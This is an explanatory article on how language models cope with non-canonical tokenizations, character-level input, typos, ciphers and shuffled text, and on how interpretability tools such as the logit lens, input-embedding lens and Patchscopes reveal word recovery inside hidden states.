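# How Interpretability Methods Explain Language Models' Handling of Unusual Input Formats

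## Unusual input formats and what must be explained

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, most of it in ordinary spelling. Yet models can often cope with words broken into single letters, words full of typing errors, messages in simple ciphers and familiar languages in unfamiliar alphabets. For example, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that the mid-sized model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 90.8% of its benchmark performance when it received every character of the input as a separate symbol.

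Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how this happens inside the network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms people can understand. Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes while it processes a misspelled word, but it is hard to work out which of those numbers matter, and for what.

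### From text to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary (a word, part of a word or a single character), and replaces each one with an identifying number, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, whose vocabularies held 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not represent any others.

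To build the tokenizer's vocabulary, an algorithm first splits every word in a corpus into characters and adds an end-of-word mark. It then counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats these two steps for a chosen number of rounds. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a corpus of four words (low, lowest, newer and wider). The first merges join "r" to the end mark, "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the "r" with its end mark. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lower" is not in the toy corpus, but it becomes "low" plus "er". In a real corpus, frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. The models that Zheng and colleagues studied start from bytes instead of characters, which makes no difference for plain English letters because each is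 one byte.

Replaying a fixed list of merges always gives the same result, so each text has exactly one canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary allows many others. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, "the" is token 1169, but tokens 83 and 258 ("t", "he") spell the same word, and so do 400 and 68 ("th", "e"). A word of *n* letters can be cut in *n* − 1 places, so it has 2^(*n*−1) tokenizations if every fragment is in the vocabulary. "France" would have 32. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) count hundreds for "Hello, world".

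Their test for whether a tokenization is canonical is to turn its tokens back into text, tokenize that text again, and check whether the same tokens return. The canonical tokenization does not always look natural. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" looks more sensible. Any other sequence of tokens that spells the same text, such as "Th" and "ing", is non-canonical. Character-level input, in which every character is its own token, is the extreme case.

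### One word, two ways through the model

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, use the question "What is the capital of France?" as a test case. Suppose "France" arrives once as a single token and once as F-r-a-n-c-e, six tokens. (The hyphens mark token boundaries; the text itself has none.)

The first step is embedding. The model stores a matrix with one row of numbers, called a vector, for each entry in the vocabulary, and it looks up the row for each token. When "France" is a single token, the lookup returns one vector, which training has shaped through every occurrence of that token. Six separate letters return six vectors, shaped by the contexts in which those letters appeared as their own tokens. None of the six is the "France" vector, and the lookup doesn't mark them as belonging together.

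The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The models in question are transformers, and each of their layers has two parts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation at position *i* as follows (leaving aside a rescaling step):

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, x_j W_{OV}^{h}, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

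The left-hand equation describes attention. Each attention head *h* computes weights *a* that determine how much position *i* takes from itself and from each earlier position *j*, and the matrix *W* determines what it takes. Because *j* ≤ *i*, no position can draw on later ones. The right-hand equation describes the feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, with attention mostly routing and combining information across positions and feed-forward layers often transforming features and retrieving facts.

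Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one position after a given layer is the hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it. The hidden state at the final "e" of F-r-a-n-c-e begins as the embedding of the letter "e", but later layers can add almost anything to it, including something close to the model's usual representation of the whole word.

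This layout limits the possible explanations. When the word is a single token, the first feed-forward layer can process the whole word. When it is split into letters, attention must combine them, because a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. Attention can only use the current and earlier positions, so the position of "r" has access to "F" and "r" but not to the later letters, and the final "e" is the first position with access to all six. Combining fragments into one representation of the word is called detokenization. The architecture does not determine whether this happens for a given word, in which layers, or whether it finishes at the "e" or at a later position such as the question mark.

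In the final step, unembedding, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a second vocabulary matrix to score every token, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In the France example, the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.9998 from the character-level input. Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting unembedding to reverse the embedding. An embedding represents the token at the current position, whereas the unembedding scores candidates for the next one. Researchers who decode hidden states must therefore choose between the two matrices, and their choice affects what they find.

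### Three families of unusual input

The unusual formats in the literature differ in what has changed, and so in what the model would have to undo.

The mildest family of unusual inputs keeps the text the same and changes only how it is split into tokens. Examples include character-level input, random tokenization (in which an experimenter randomly splits the canonical tokens into smaller pieces), and writing 1000000 as "1", "000", "000" where the tokenizer would produce "100", "000", "0". Typing into an interface that always applies the canonical tokenizer cannot produce such input, so someone has to bypass the tokenizer and give the model token IDs directly. These inputs are attractive for experiments because the tokens vary while spelling and meaning stay fixed.

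Typing errors, swapped letters and scrambled words change the text itself. The tokenizer runs normally, but a misspelling like "Frnace" is unlikely to have its own token and will probably be split into fragments. The model then has to join the fragments and also recover the right word from the wrong letters. Text also counts as altered when a user separates its letters with actual spaces or hyphens, although papers often print character-level input the same way.

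Changing how a word is split into tokens leaves its spelling intact, but language models can have trouble telling an unusual split from a misspelling. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B models a misspelled word next to a correctly spelled word in a non-canonical tokenization and asked which one contained the error. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Both models still recognised the words, since they succeeded more than 90% of the time when asked to repeat a non-canonically tokenized word and correct any typos.

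The remaining family of formats keeps the content but replaces the characters, using another script or a code. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of the name Barack Obama, which is Барак Обама in Russian and バラク・オバマ in Japanese. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as ROT-13, "France" becomes "Senapr". Joining these letters doesn't help unless the model can also map the new symbols to the old ones or associate the new form directly with the meaning. A mechanism that researchers find for character-level input may therefore play little or no part here.

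### Degrees of unfamiliarity

Papers often call all these formats out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The term implies a sharp division between formats that resemble the training data and formats that don't, which fits some cases better than others.

Of the unusual input formats, non-canonical tokenization comes closest to being absent from training data. Vieira and colleagues point out that if a deterministic tokenizer prepared the data, non-canonical sequences cannot occur in it, however large the corpus. But single-letter tokens do occur, in abbreviations, rare names and spelled-out words. Models also learn a good deal about spelling. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on spelling 1,000 single-token words, and they scored 99.8% and 99.9%. Some training pipelines are also not fully deterministic. Zheng and colleagues note that the developers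 of DeepSeek-V3 randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks during training, so the model's training data included at least a few non-canonical sequences.

Typing errors are widespread on the web, and common ones appear far more often than random scrambles. This difference in frequency is clearest for ciphers, because people have counted them. Internet forums use ROT-13 to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers, and *Embers of Autoregression* reports that it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of two. Although the two ciphers are equally simple, the GPT-4 of 2023 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from ROT-13 but produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it" from the shift of two. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 write out its decoding letter by letter.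 Accuracy spiked at a shift of 13, even though 13 needs the most steps of any shift if one can count in either direction. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. The most likely reason is that ROT-13 is so frequent in the training data.

These models are old and their error rates are out of date, but the methodological problem remains. A model that handles an unusual format well may be applying a general procedure, or it may have seen that format often in training, so an explanation that holds for ROT-13 may fail for rarer shift ciphers.

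### Present, used, and by what route

Suppose a researcher can decode the word "France" from the hidden state at the last letter of F-r-a-n-c-e. To show that the model assembles the word and then uses it to answer a question, the researcher needs separate evidence for three claims: the hidden states contain the information, the model uses it, and it got there by a particular route.

Researchers have long worried that a model may not use the information its representations contain. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites Elazar and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that successfully extracting a property from a representation is no evidence for or against the model's using it. They instead deleted the property and checked whether the model's behaviour changed, and as a control they deleted the same number of random directions. Yang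 and colleagues raise the same concern about split words, since a decodable word could be a by-product of the computation rather than a step in it.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a model cannot use a property that its representations do not encode. In practice, failing to find a property is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it than this principle suggests. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found mismatches in both directions. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the hidden states at the objects' positions, but swapping those states between runs no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the answer, although little information about the count could be decoded there. Those middle-layer states may have carried an intermediate signal that later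 layers used to work out the count. So a researcher who looks only for the finished word could miss the information a model uses to work it out.

The route is the hardest of the three to establish. Yang and colleagues blocked attention only among the six letters of "France" in the question. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, with Rome at 0.17 and Berlin at 0.12. The model still favored capitals, so it had retained the question but lost much of the information about which country was meant. For this one prompt, that is good evidence that the route runs through attention between the letters, but it does not show that this is the only route. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention supports a claim about what that change does under the tested conditions, not a claim to have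 found *the* mechanism.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide interpretability methods into those for observing a network and those for intervening in it. This division fits these questions fairly well. The first five tools below are for observing, and the other four for intervening.

- The logit lens decodes a hidden state with the output vocabulary matrix before the last layer, and so addresses whether information about the coming token is already present.
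- To ask whether the identity of the current word is present, researchers use the input-embedding lens, the same operation with the input matrix.
- The recovery score measures presence across a whole text, as the share of its distinct canonical tokens that can be decoded from one layer.
- Canonicity, the cosine similarity between the late hidden states of a split word and of the same word as one token, also bears on presence, though it does not identify the word.
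- A probe is a simple classifier fitted to hidden states, and its accuracy shows whether a chosen piece of information is present in them.
- Subspace removal tests use, by deleting a direction from the hidden state and measuring the damage.
- Attention knockout tests the route by preventing chosen positions from attending to others, as in the France example.
- With activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another, researchers can test use and then narrow down the route place by place.
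- Ablation switches off a single component, such as an attention head, to see whether the route depends on it.

Unusual input complicates the use of any interpretability tool that must be trained. A probe trained on hidden states from ordinary text may be out of distribution on scrambled text even where the model is not, in which case a low score could reflect the probe's limits rather than missing information.

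## How well models cope with unusual inputs

Zheng and colleagues tested three open models on 20 benchmarks covering science, common sense, trivia, reading comprehension and mathematics. Each model answered the same questions in three forms: canonical tokens, character-level input, and a random tokenization drawn uniformly from all the ways of cutting the canonical tokens into smaller ones. The table gives retention, the accuracy on the altered input as a share of accuracy on the canonical input, averaged over benchmarks.

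| Model | Random | Character-level | Character-level, multiple choice only | Character-level, short answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |

Retention makes weak results look better than they are because it includes correct answers a model could get by guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% under character-level input. That is 43% retention, but guessing gets 25%, so the model kept less than a fifth of its margin over guessing. Qwen fell only from 94.4% to 90.8% on the same questions, so it was robust to the change. On Winogrande, where each question has two options, Qwen scored 46.0% with canonical tokens, which is below the 50% expected from guessing,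 so its 93% retention there is not evidence of robustness.

All three models retained more of their performance on short-answer tasks than on multiple choice, even though guessing helps less on short-answer tasks. Models generally reply in canonical tokens whatever the prompt looks like, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer replies help because the model can soon draw on the canonical tokens it has already written. They also varied how finely they split the text by making the tokenizer skip each merge with a set probability. The models generally retained less performance when the text was split more finely.

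Size does not explain the spread, since Qwen and OLMo-2 both have about 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues found a similar divide on four question-answering benchmarks, where character-level input lowered Gemma-2-9B's scores by 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 30.8 to 35.8. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, models with higher canonical accuracy were also more robust, but some newer models don't fit this pattern. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared several families on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* differently split prompts led to a working program, and compared this with sampling *k* programs from the canonical prompt. Qwen3-8B did almost equally well both ways, while the gap was much larger for Gemma 3.

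The newest models in any of these studies are Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both from 2025. Outsiders mostly cannot run such tests on closed models, because they usually cannot give them token IDs directly. The retention figures therefore describe small and mid-sized open models and may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Tasks that get easier

An unusual tokenization can improve accuracy on some tasks. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sums and differences of ten-digit numbers, such as 8492079913 + 4877278482. The model's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so the first number becomes 849, 207, 991, 3. The last group can hold one, two or three digits, and its size changes the place value of every earlier group. When the researchers grouped digits from the right instead (8, 492, 079, 913), each group's place value was a fixed power of a thousand, as with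 commas in ordinary notation. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without further training.

Character-level input helped the same model count letters in a word (from 66.5% to 73.5%) and find words whose initials spell a given acronym (from 49.7% to 57.4%). These gains make sense if separate tokens give the model easier access to the letters. The largest gain, from 68.6% to 82.9%, came on choosing the right description of a piece of code. This gain is harder to explain because the task depends on what the code does, and spelling seems to matter little. Zheng and colleagues built these tasks to look for improvements and report them for one model, so the results show that such gains are possible but don't establish a general rate.

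Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect on tasks they had not chosen to show it. Resplitting the prompt into different tokens made OLMo-2 less reliable on HumanEval overall, but the model solved a few problems only from resplit prompts. Resplitting left the text unchanged, so the difference must come from how the model processed the tokens.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The models discussed so far had all been instruction-tuned. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers usually turn it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example instructions paired with good responses, followed by further training that rewards preferred or correct answers. A chat template marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins.

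Zheng and colleagues compared the training stages of two model families on open-ended instructions in character-level form. They scored spelling as the share of words in the reply that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words. The base models scored at most 0.317. When someone who likes having guests asked for a recipe, one base model gave the garbled but on-topic reply, "that you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome". Most of the improvement over the base models came from supervised fine-tuning alone.

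To find out which part of fine-tuning mattered for robustness, the researchers trained the small base model Llama-3.2-1B on instruction data and changed one element at a time. The ordinary procedure gave a spelling score of 0.786. The model stayed robust when it learned to predict the instructions as well as the responses, and when the plain labels "Question" and "Answer" replaced the chat template. Removing the template, so that the response directly followed the instruction, cut the score to 0.070. A template alone wasn't enough, since the score was only 0.181 when the researchers split ordinary responses at an arbitrary point and put the halves into the two turns.

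A simple explanation fits these results. A base model that receives what looks like badly misspelled text continues in the same style, as you would expect from a text predictor. Fine-tuning on separate turns teaches the model to write fluent replies however the instruction looks. Without a template, nothing marks the end of the instruction, so the model goes back to continuing the odd text. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one training set, and the spelling score measures what the model writes, which is a poor guide to what it has understood.

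### Separating understanding from writing

For this reason, Zheng and colleagues also had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B repeat split words and tell them apart from misspellings, using 500 common English words. The base model repeated the words correctly 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, although the base model's longer replies were much worse.

Both models scored near chance on the misspelling test. Zheng and colleagues made each misspelling by adding, removing or replacing one letter. After ten worked examples, the model had to pick the misspelled word from a pair such as "farmer", split into single letters, and "farme", in canonical tokens. The researchers conclude that both models treat words split into characters as misspelled. That is plausible, but a model that could not do the task would also score 50%. They do not report how often the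 models succeed when both words are in canonical tokens, which would distinguish between these explanations.

A model could pass the repetition test by using learned spellings to turn six letters into the matching word token, without determining what the word means. The test result shows that the base model can identify the word, and the on-topic recipe reply suggests that it can sometimes use the meaning too.

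Jain and colleagues add evidence from the training process itself. They showed OLMo-2-7B a Wikipedia passage in randomly split tokens, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, with a note that the two texts were identical. If the model can read the split version, the canonical version should become easy to predict. They measured this as the average surprisal per token,

$$h(W) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(e_t \mid e_{<t}, W),$$

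where *e* are the *T* canonical tokens and *W* is whatever comes before the passage. Without the split copy, *h* was about 2.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8% for the correct next token. With it, *h* fell to about 0.06, or 94%. Those figures are for the instruction-tuned model, but when the researchers repeated the measurement on checkpoints saved during pretraining, the benefit of the split copy was already growing.

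On HumanEval, success with resplit prompts also rose slowly during pretraining and then jumped at supervised fine-tuning. Success with canonical prompts jumped at the same point, so part of the apparent gain in robustness may be a general gain in following instructions. Jain and colleagues say the reason for the parallel rise is unclear. Together with the repetition test, their results suggest that the ability to read split text begins in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly makes it visible in the model's answers.

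### Other languages

Nearly all of these experiments used English. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on character-level Chinese, where it lost 3.6 points on a general knowledge test and 2.0 on school mathematics. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in up to 27 languages. On average across tasks and languages, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its canonical accuracy under random tokenization and 41.0% under character-level input. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and 16.1%, and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% and 20.9%.

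The averages do not show how widely results differed between languages. Qwen3-8B stayed near its canonical accuracy in English even when the text was split into very small pieces, but lost much more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. The advantage of short-answer tasks was also inconsistent. With character-level input, Llama lost more on multilingual mathematics problems (48.7%) than on any multiple-choice task, whereas Gemma lost least on the two short-answer tasks.

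Ghosh and Jyothi link robustness to fragmentation, the average number of tokens the tokenizer uses per word. Resplitting tended to hurt performance more in languages whose canonical text was more fragmented. For individual science questions, they fitted a statistical model that uses a question's fragmentation, and whether the language model answered the canonical version correctly, to predict whether it answers the resplit version correctly. In English, one extra token per word cut the odds of a correct answer to about a third. The effects in Basque and Italian were small, so fragmentation cannot be the whole explanation. The amount of training text in each language probably matters too, but Ghosh and Jyothi did not separate its effect from that of fragmentation.

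Splitting text also makes it longer, and length alone might cause trouble. To check, the researchers repeated the science questions with tokenizations about as long as the canonical one and concluded that the gap largely persists. Their figures support only the weaker claim that token boundaries matter in some languages even when length hardly changes. For tokenizations up to 5% longer than the canonical one, the average loss over 24 languages was about 2.8 points. Hungarian lost 7.8, English lost 0.1 and French gained 0.4. These tokenizations may also split most words the same way as the canonical one, which would by itself make the loss small.

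A high retention score is close to meaningless in languages that a model's tokenizer already splits almost into single characters. Qwen3's tokenizer does this to Gujarati, leaving roughly a dozen possible tokenizations for a typical sentence, against about 10^60 with Gemma 3's. Switching to character-level Gujarati therefore barely changed Qwen3-8B's input, and the model lost only 1.5 points, while Gemma-3-12B lost 10.4. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine such languages out of their main comparison.

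Fine-tuning on varied tokenizations improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy more than its robustness. Training on English questions, each in 30 tokenizations, raised average character-level accuracy across languages from 66.0% to 69.2%. Canonical accuracy rose by about as much, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss from character-level tokenization fell only from 16.0% to 15.5%. Training on 30 canonical copies of each question instead raised character-level accuracy to 67.9%, so more than half of the gain did not require varied tokenizations.

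Existing models differ in training data and architecture as well as tokenizer, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about one billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. They tested the models on altered text in five languages, including typing errors, missing accents and lookalike characters. These changes reduced performance more in the other languages than in English. A model that reads raw bytes, with a vocabulary of 259 tokens, was among the most robust. One wrong letter changes only a byte or two of its input, but can change several tokens for a model with a large vocabulary. Tokenizer design affected robustness more than model size did.

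### Shuffled and noisy text

Some text that looks like nonsense to people still conveys its content to a model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies strings in which words from an ordinary sentence appear out of order among code fragments, punctuation and unrelated foreign words. The tokenizer runs normally on these strings, but the model has to find the relevant words and work out how they belong together.

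The two question sets were designed to limit shortcuts. One used invented companies and people, so that a model could not answer from memory. The other used 100 easy mathematics problems, which a model could not solve just by picking out a name or a number. In both, the background text was scrambled but the question stayed in plain English. Five models that were not used to produce the scrambled text recovered 82.0% of their normal accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6% on the mathematics.

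Much of the models' success with the unnatural strings comes from the original words that remain in them. When Duan and colleagues shuffled the original words and inserted exclamation marks, the same five models still answered 54% of the factual questions, compared with 80% for the unnatural strings and 98% for normal text. On the mathematics problems, the figures were 27%, 54% and 88%. An automated search had also selected the strings that two other models could best translate back into English, so they are a poor guide to how models handle arbitrary noise.

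Other checks also suggest that keywords matter. Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time and measured how far the model's final hidden state moved. Deleting words from the original sentence generally moved it more than deleting the surrounding noise. When they searched for strings that contained none of the original words, performance was much worse.

Models don't need instruction tuning to have this ability. Given eight worked examples in normal English, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B kept 53% and 48% of their accuracy on the mathematics problems. Like the repetition test on split words, this result shows that base models can extract content from strange input when the task makes the form of the answer clear.

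### What the scores leave open

Suppose a model answers "Paris" when "France" is entered as six separate letters. It may have combined the letters into something like its usual representation of France and then continued as normal, which is the explanation Yang and colleagues favor and call word recovery. It may have learned to connect the letter sequence directly with facts about the country, without forming the usual representation of the word. Or it may have identified only part of the input and guessed the rest. If a question begins with "What is", mentions a capital and contains an "F" and an "r", few answers are likely, and multiple-choice options reduce the number further.

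Some of the behavioral results are evidence against one explanation in a particular setting. Guessing from context cannot explain the results of the repetition test, because an isolated word has no context, but it could explain much of the success on shuffled text. Better letter counting under character-level input shows that the model can use the separate letters, but the model could also be assembling them into a word. A fall in accuracy does not show which step failed. The model may not have identified the word, or it may have identified it too late for the layers that retrieve facts about it. The model may even handle different words in the same prompt differently, assembling common words and guessing rare ones, and a benchmark would record only the final answer.

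## Decoding words from hidden states

If a model turns F-r-a-n-c-e into something like its usual representation of France, the word should show up in the hidden states at those six positions. The simplest way to look for it is to compare each hidden state with the model's own vectors for the tokens in its vocabulary. This requires no training, and it identifies the closest token at every position in every layer.

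### The logit lens and the input-embedding lens

Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_k$ for the update that layer $k$ adds to it. The model's scores for the next token are then

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big),$$

where $W_U$ is the output vocabulary matrix and LN is a rescaling step called layer normalization. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens by setting all the later updates to zero:

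$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards its final prediction from layer to layer.

The logit lens shows which token the model would predict next if it stopped at layer $\ell$. In "What is the capital of France?", the token after the last letter of "France" is the question mark, so a logit lens that worked perfectly there would return "?" and give no information about France.

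To find out which word a position represents now, researchers use the input matrix instead:

$$\mathrm{InputLens}(h_\ell) = \arg\max_v \; e_v \cdot h_\ell.$$

Here $e_v$ is the vector that the model looks up for token $v$, and the formula picks the token whose vector has the largest dot product with the hidden state. When "France" is a single token, the hidden state at its position starts out as exactly $e_{\text{France}}$. If the model builds the same representation from six letters, the hidden state at the final "e" should come to resemble that vector more than any other. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, switched to the input matrix for this reason. Because a dot product favors long vectors, they repeated one experiment with cosine similarity, which ignores length, and got nearly identical results.

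Some models use the same matrix for input and output, as *VISIT* (2023) notes of the GPT models. The choice of matrix then makes no difference, and a decoded word could be either the current word or a prediction of the next one. The logit lens doesn't always return a prediction of the next word. Belrose and colleagues found that in two older open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

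They also found that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average decoded distribution differed from the average final one by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest models they compared in another family differed by 0.0068 bits. One cause is that layers encode information differently, so a matrix that fits the last layer can misread an earlier one. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

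$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ so that the decoded distribution matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This made decoding much more reliable, but it doesn't suit split words because the correction pulls the readout further towards the next token and away from the current word. Like other trained tools, the tuned lens is also weaker on unusual input, since Belrose and colleagues fitted it on ordinary text.

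### Whole words at the last fragment

The earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues covers artificially split words, typos and words without their own token. Most of its figures come from Llama2-7B, an open model with 32 layers, and three other models of similar size showed the same trends.

Their first experiment tested whether hidden states distinguish words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words while keeping each in a typical position, so that "ing", for example, stayed at the end. A simple classifier then labeled each last token's hidden state based on the four most similar examples in its training set. Accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

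A model could score well here by registering that certain tokens often occur together. To check, the researchers ran the classifier on the second-to-last token of longer words, where accuracy reached only 61%, so a familiar beginning is not enough. This control can't distinguish recognizing a word from recognizing a familiar whole sequence, but for most words the two are much the same. The classifier also rejected the rare word "Unitarianism" and accepted the invented "nonwith", which suggests that familiarity plays a role.

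A model can tell words from nonwords without identifying the word, so the next experiment used the input-embedding lens. Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words from Wikipedia text, split each at random into two to five fragments, and gave the model the 100 preceding tokens as context. They counted a success only if the original word was the single closest match at the last fragment. The success rate was high from layer 8 onwards, peaked at more than 80% in layer 15, and then fell, possibly because the later layers shift to predicting the next token. The best layer varied by word, and 93.2% of the words were decodable in at least one layer.

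Words with typing errors were harder to decode. The researchers swapped two neighboring letters, deleted a letter or inserted one. For example, a swap turned "development", a single token, into "develpoment", which became four tokens: "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". About 40% of the damaged words decoded to the correct spelling in the best layers, and 66% did so in at least one layer. Wrong letters would be expected to lower the rate, but the successes show that the process tolerates some wrong fragments.

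Context might explain part of this success, since 100 tokens of an encyclopedia article often make the next word easy to guess, but it can't be the main explanation. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the context, they saw similar trends with slightly lower rates.

### Words with no vector of their own

Llama 2's vocabulary has no entry for "unhappiness", so the tokenizer always splits it into "un", "h" and "appiness". Neither matrix therefore contains a vector for the whole word to compare with the hidden state. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues applied Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself as the decoder. They inserted the hidden state at the last fragment into a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", in place of the embedding of X. If the model continued with "un", "h", "appiness", they counted the word as decoded.

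*Patchscopes* (2024) presents this as one case of a general scheme. The researcher chooses a prompt, position, model and layer to take a hidden state from, and another set of these to put it into. The logit lens also fits this scheme, since it transfers a hidden state straight to the end of the model.

Llama2-7B repeated 64% of the multi-token words correctly when given their hidden states from layers 5 to 7, although it had never received such vectors as input before. It could not repeat 22.6% of the words from any layer's hidden states. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from what they call the model's inner lexicon, a store of known words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

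Success in this test does not prove that the model has merged the fragments into one word, because it could produce the three tokens of "unhappiness" in order from a vector that stores them separately. The early peak is also hard to compare with layer 15 for split words. A vocabulary lens requires the hidden state to lie close to one fixed vector, whereas Patchscopes lets the whole model process it. The model was also trained on "un", "h", "appiness" in exactly that form, but not on the random fragments.

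An application of the method gives better evidence that the vectors behave like words. Kaplan and colleagues added each multi-token word that Patchscopes had decoded to Llama 2's vocabulary, building its entry from the hidden state at the word's last fragment. They briefly fitted the new entries but kept the model's own weights frozen. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% with its original vocabulary. Accuracy was only 47.3% when they built the entries by averaging the fragments' vectors instead, so the hidden state holds something more useful than that average.

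About 73% of the candidate words from English Wikipedia passed the decoding test for this lexicon, compared with 58% from biomedical abstracts and 16% from Arabic Wikipedia. This order is plausible because Llama 2's training data was mostly English. It suggests that conclusions about English words may not carry over to languages that are less common in the training data.

### Retrieval by the feed-forward layers

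Kaplan and colleagues propose that the word forms in two steps. Attention first collects the fragments at the last position. The feed-forward layers then use them to look up a stored representation of the word, which they add to the hidden state until it dominates.

To study the collecting step, they measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2, the second token attended to the first more strongly than ordinary single-token words attend to the token before them, but from layer 3 to layer 17 it attended less. This fits a model that gathers the fragments early and uses them little afterward, though attention weights alone don't show what information moved. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) also places a similar two-step process in the early layers, but only for words that have a single-token form.

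To study the lookup step, Kaplan and colleagues took the words with typing errors and applied the lens to the output of each feed-forward layer instead of the full hidden state. The correct word appeared in at least one feed-forward output for 70% of the words, slightly more than the 66% for hidden states. It also appeared a few layers earlier, as expected if these outputs add the word to the hidden state.

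The researchers then tested words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est", each split into a root and a suffix ("eat", "ing"). For each word, they set to zero only the feed-forward outputs at the suffix that decoded to the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers. The share of words decodable from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, while zeroing the same number of random outputs made little difference.

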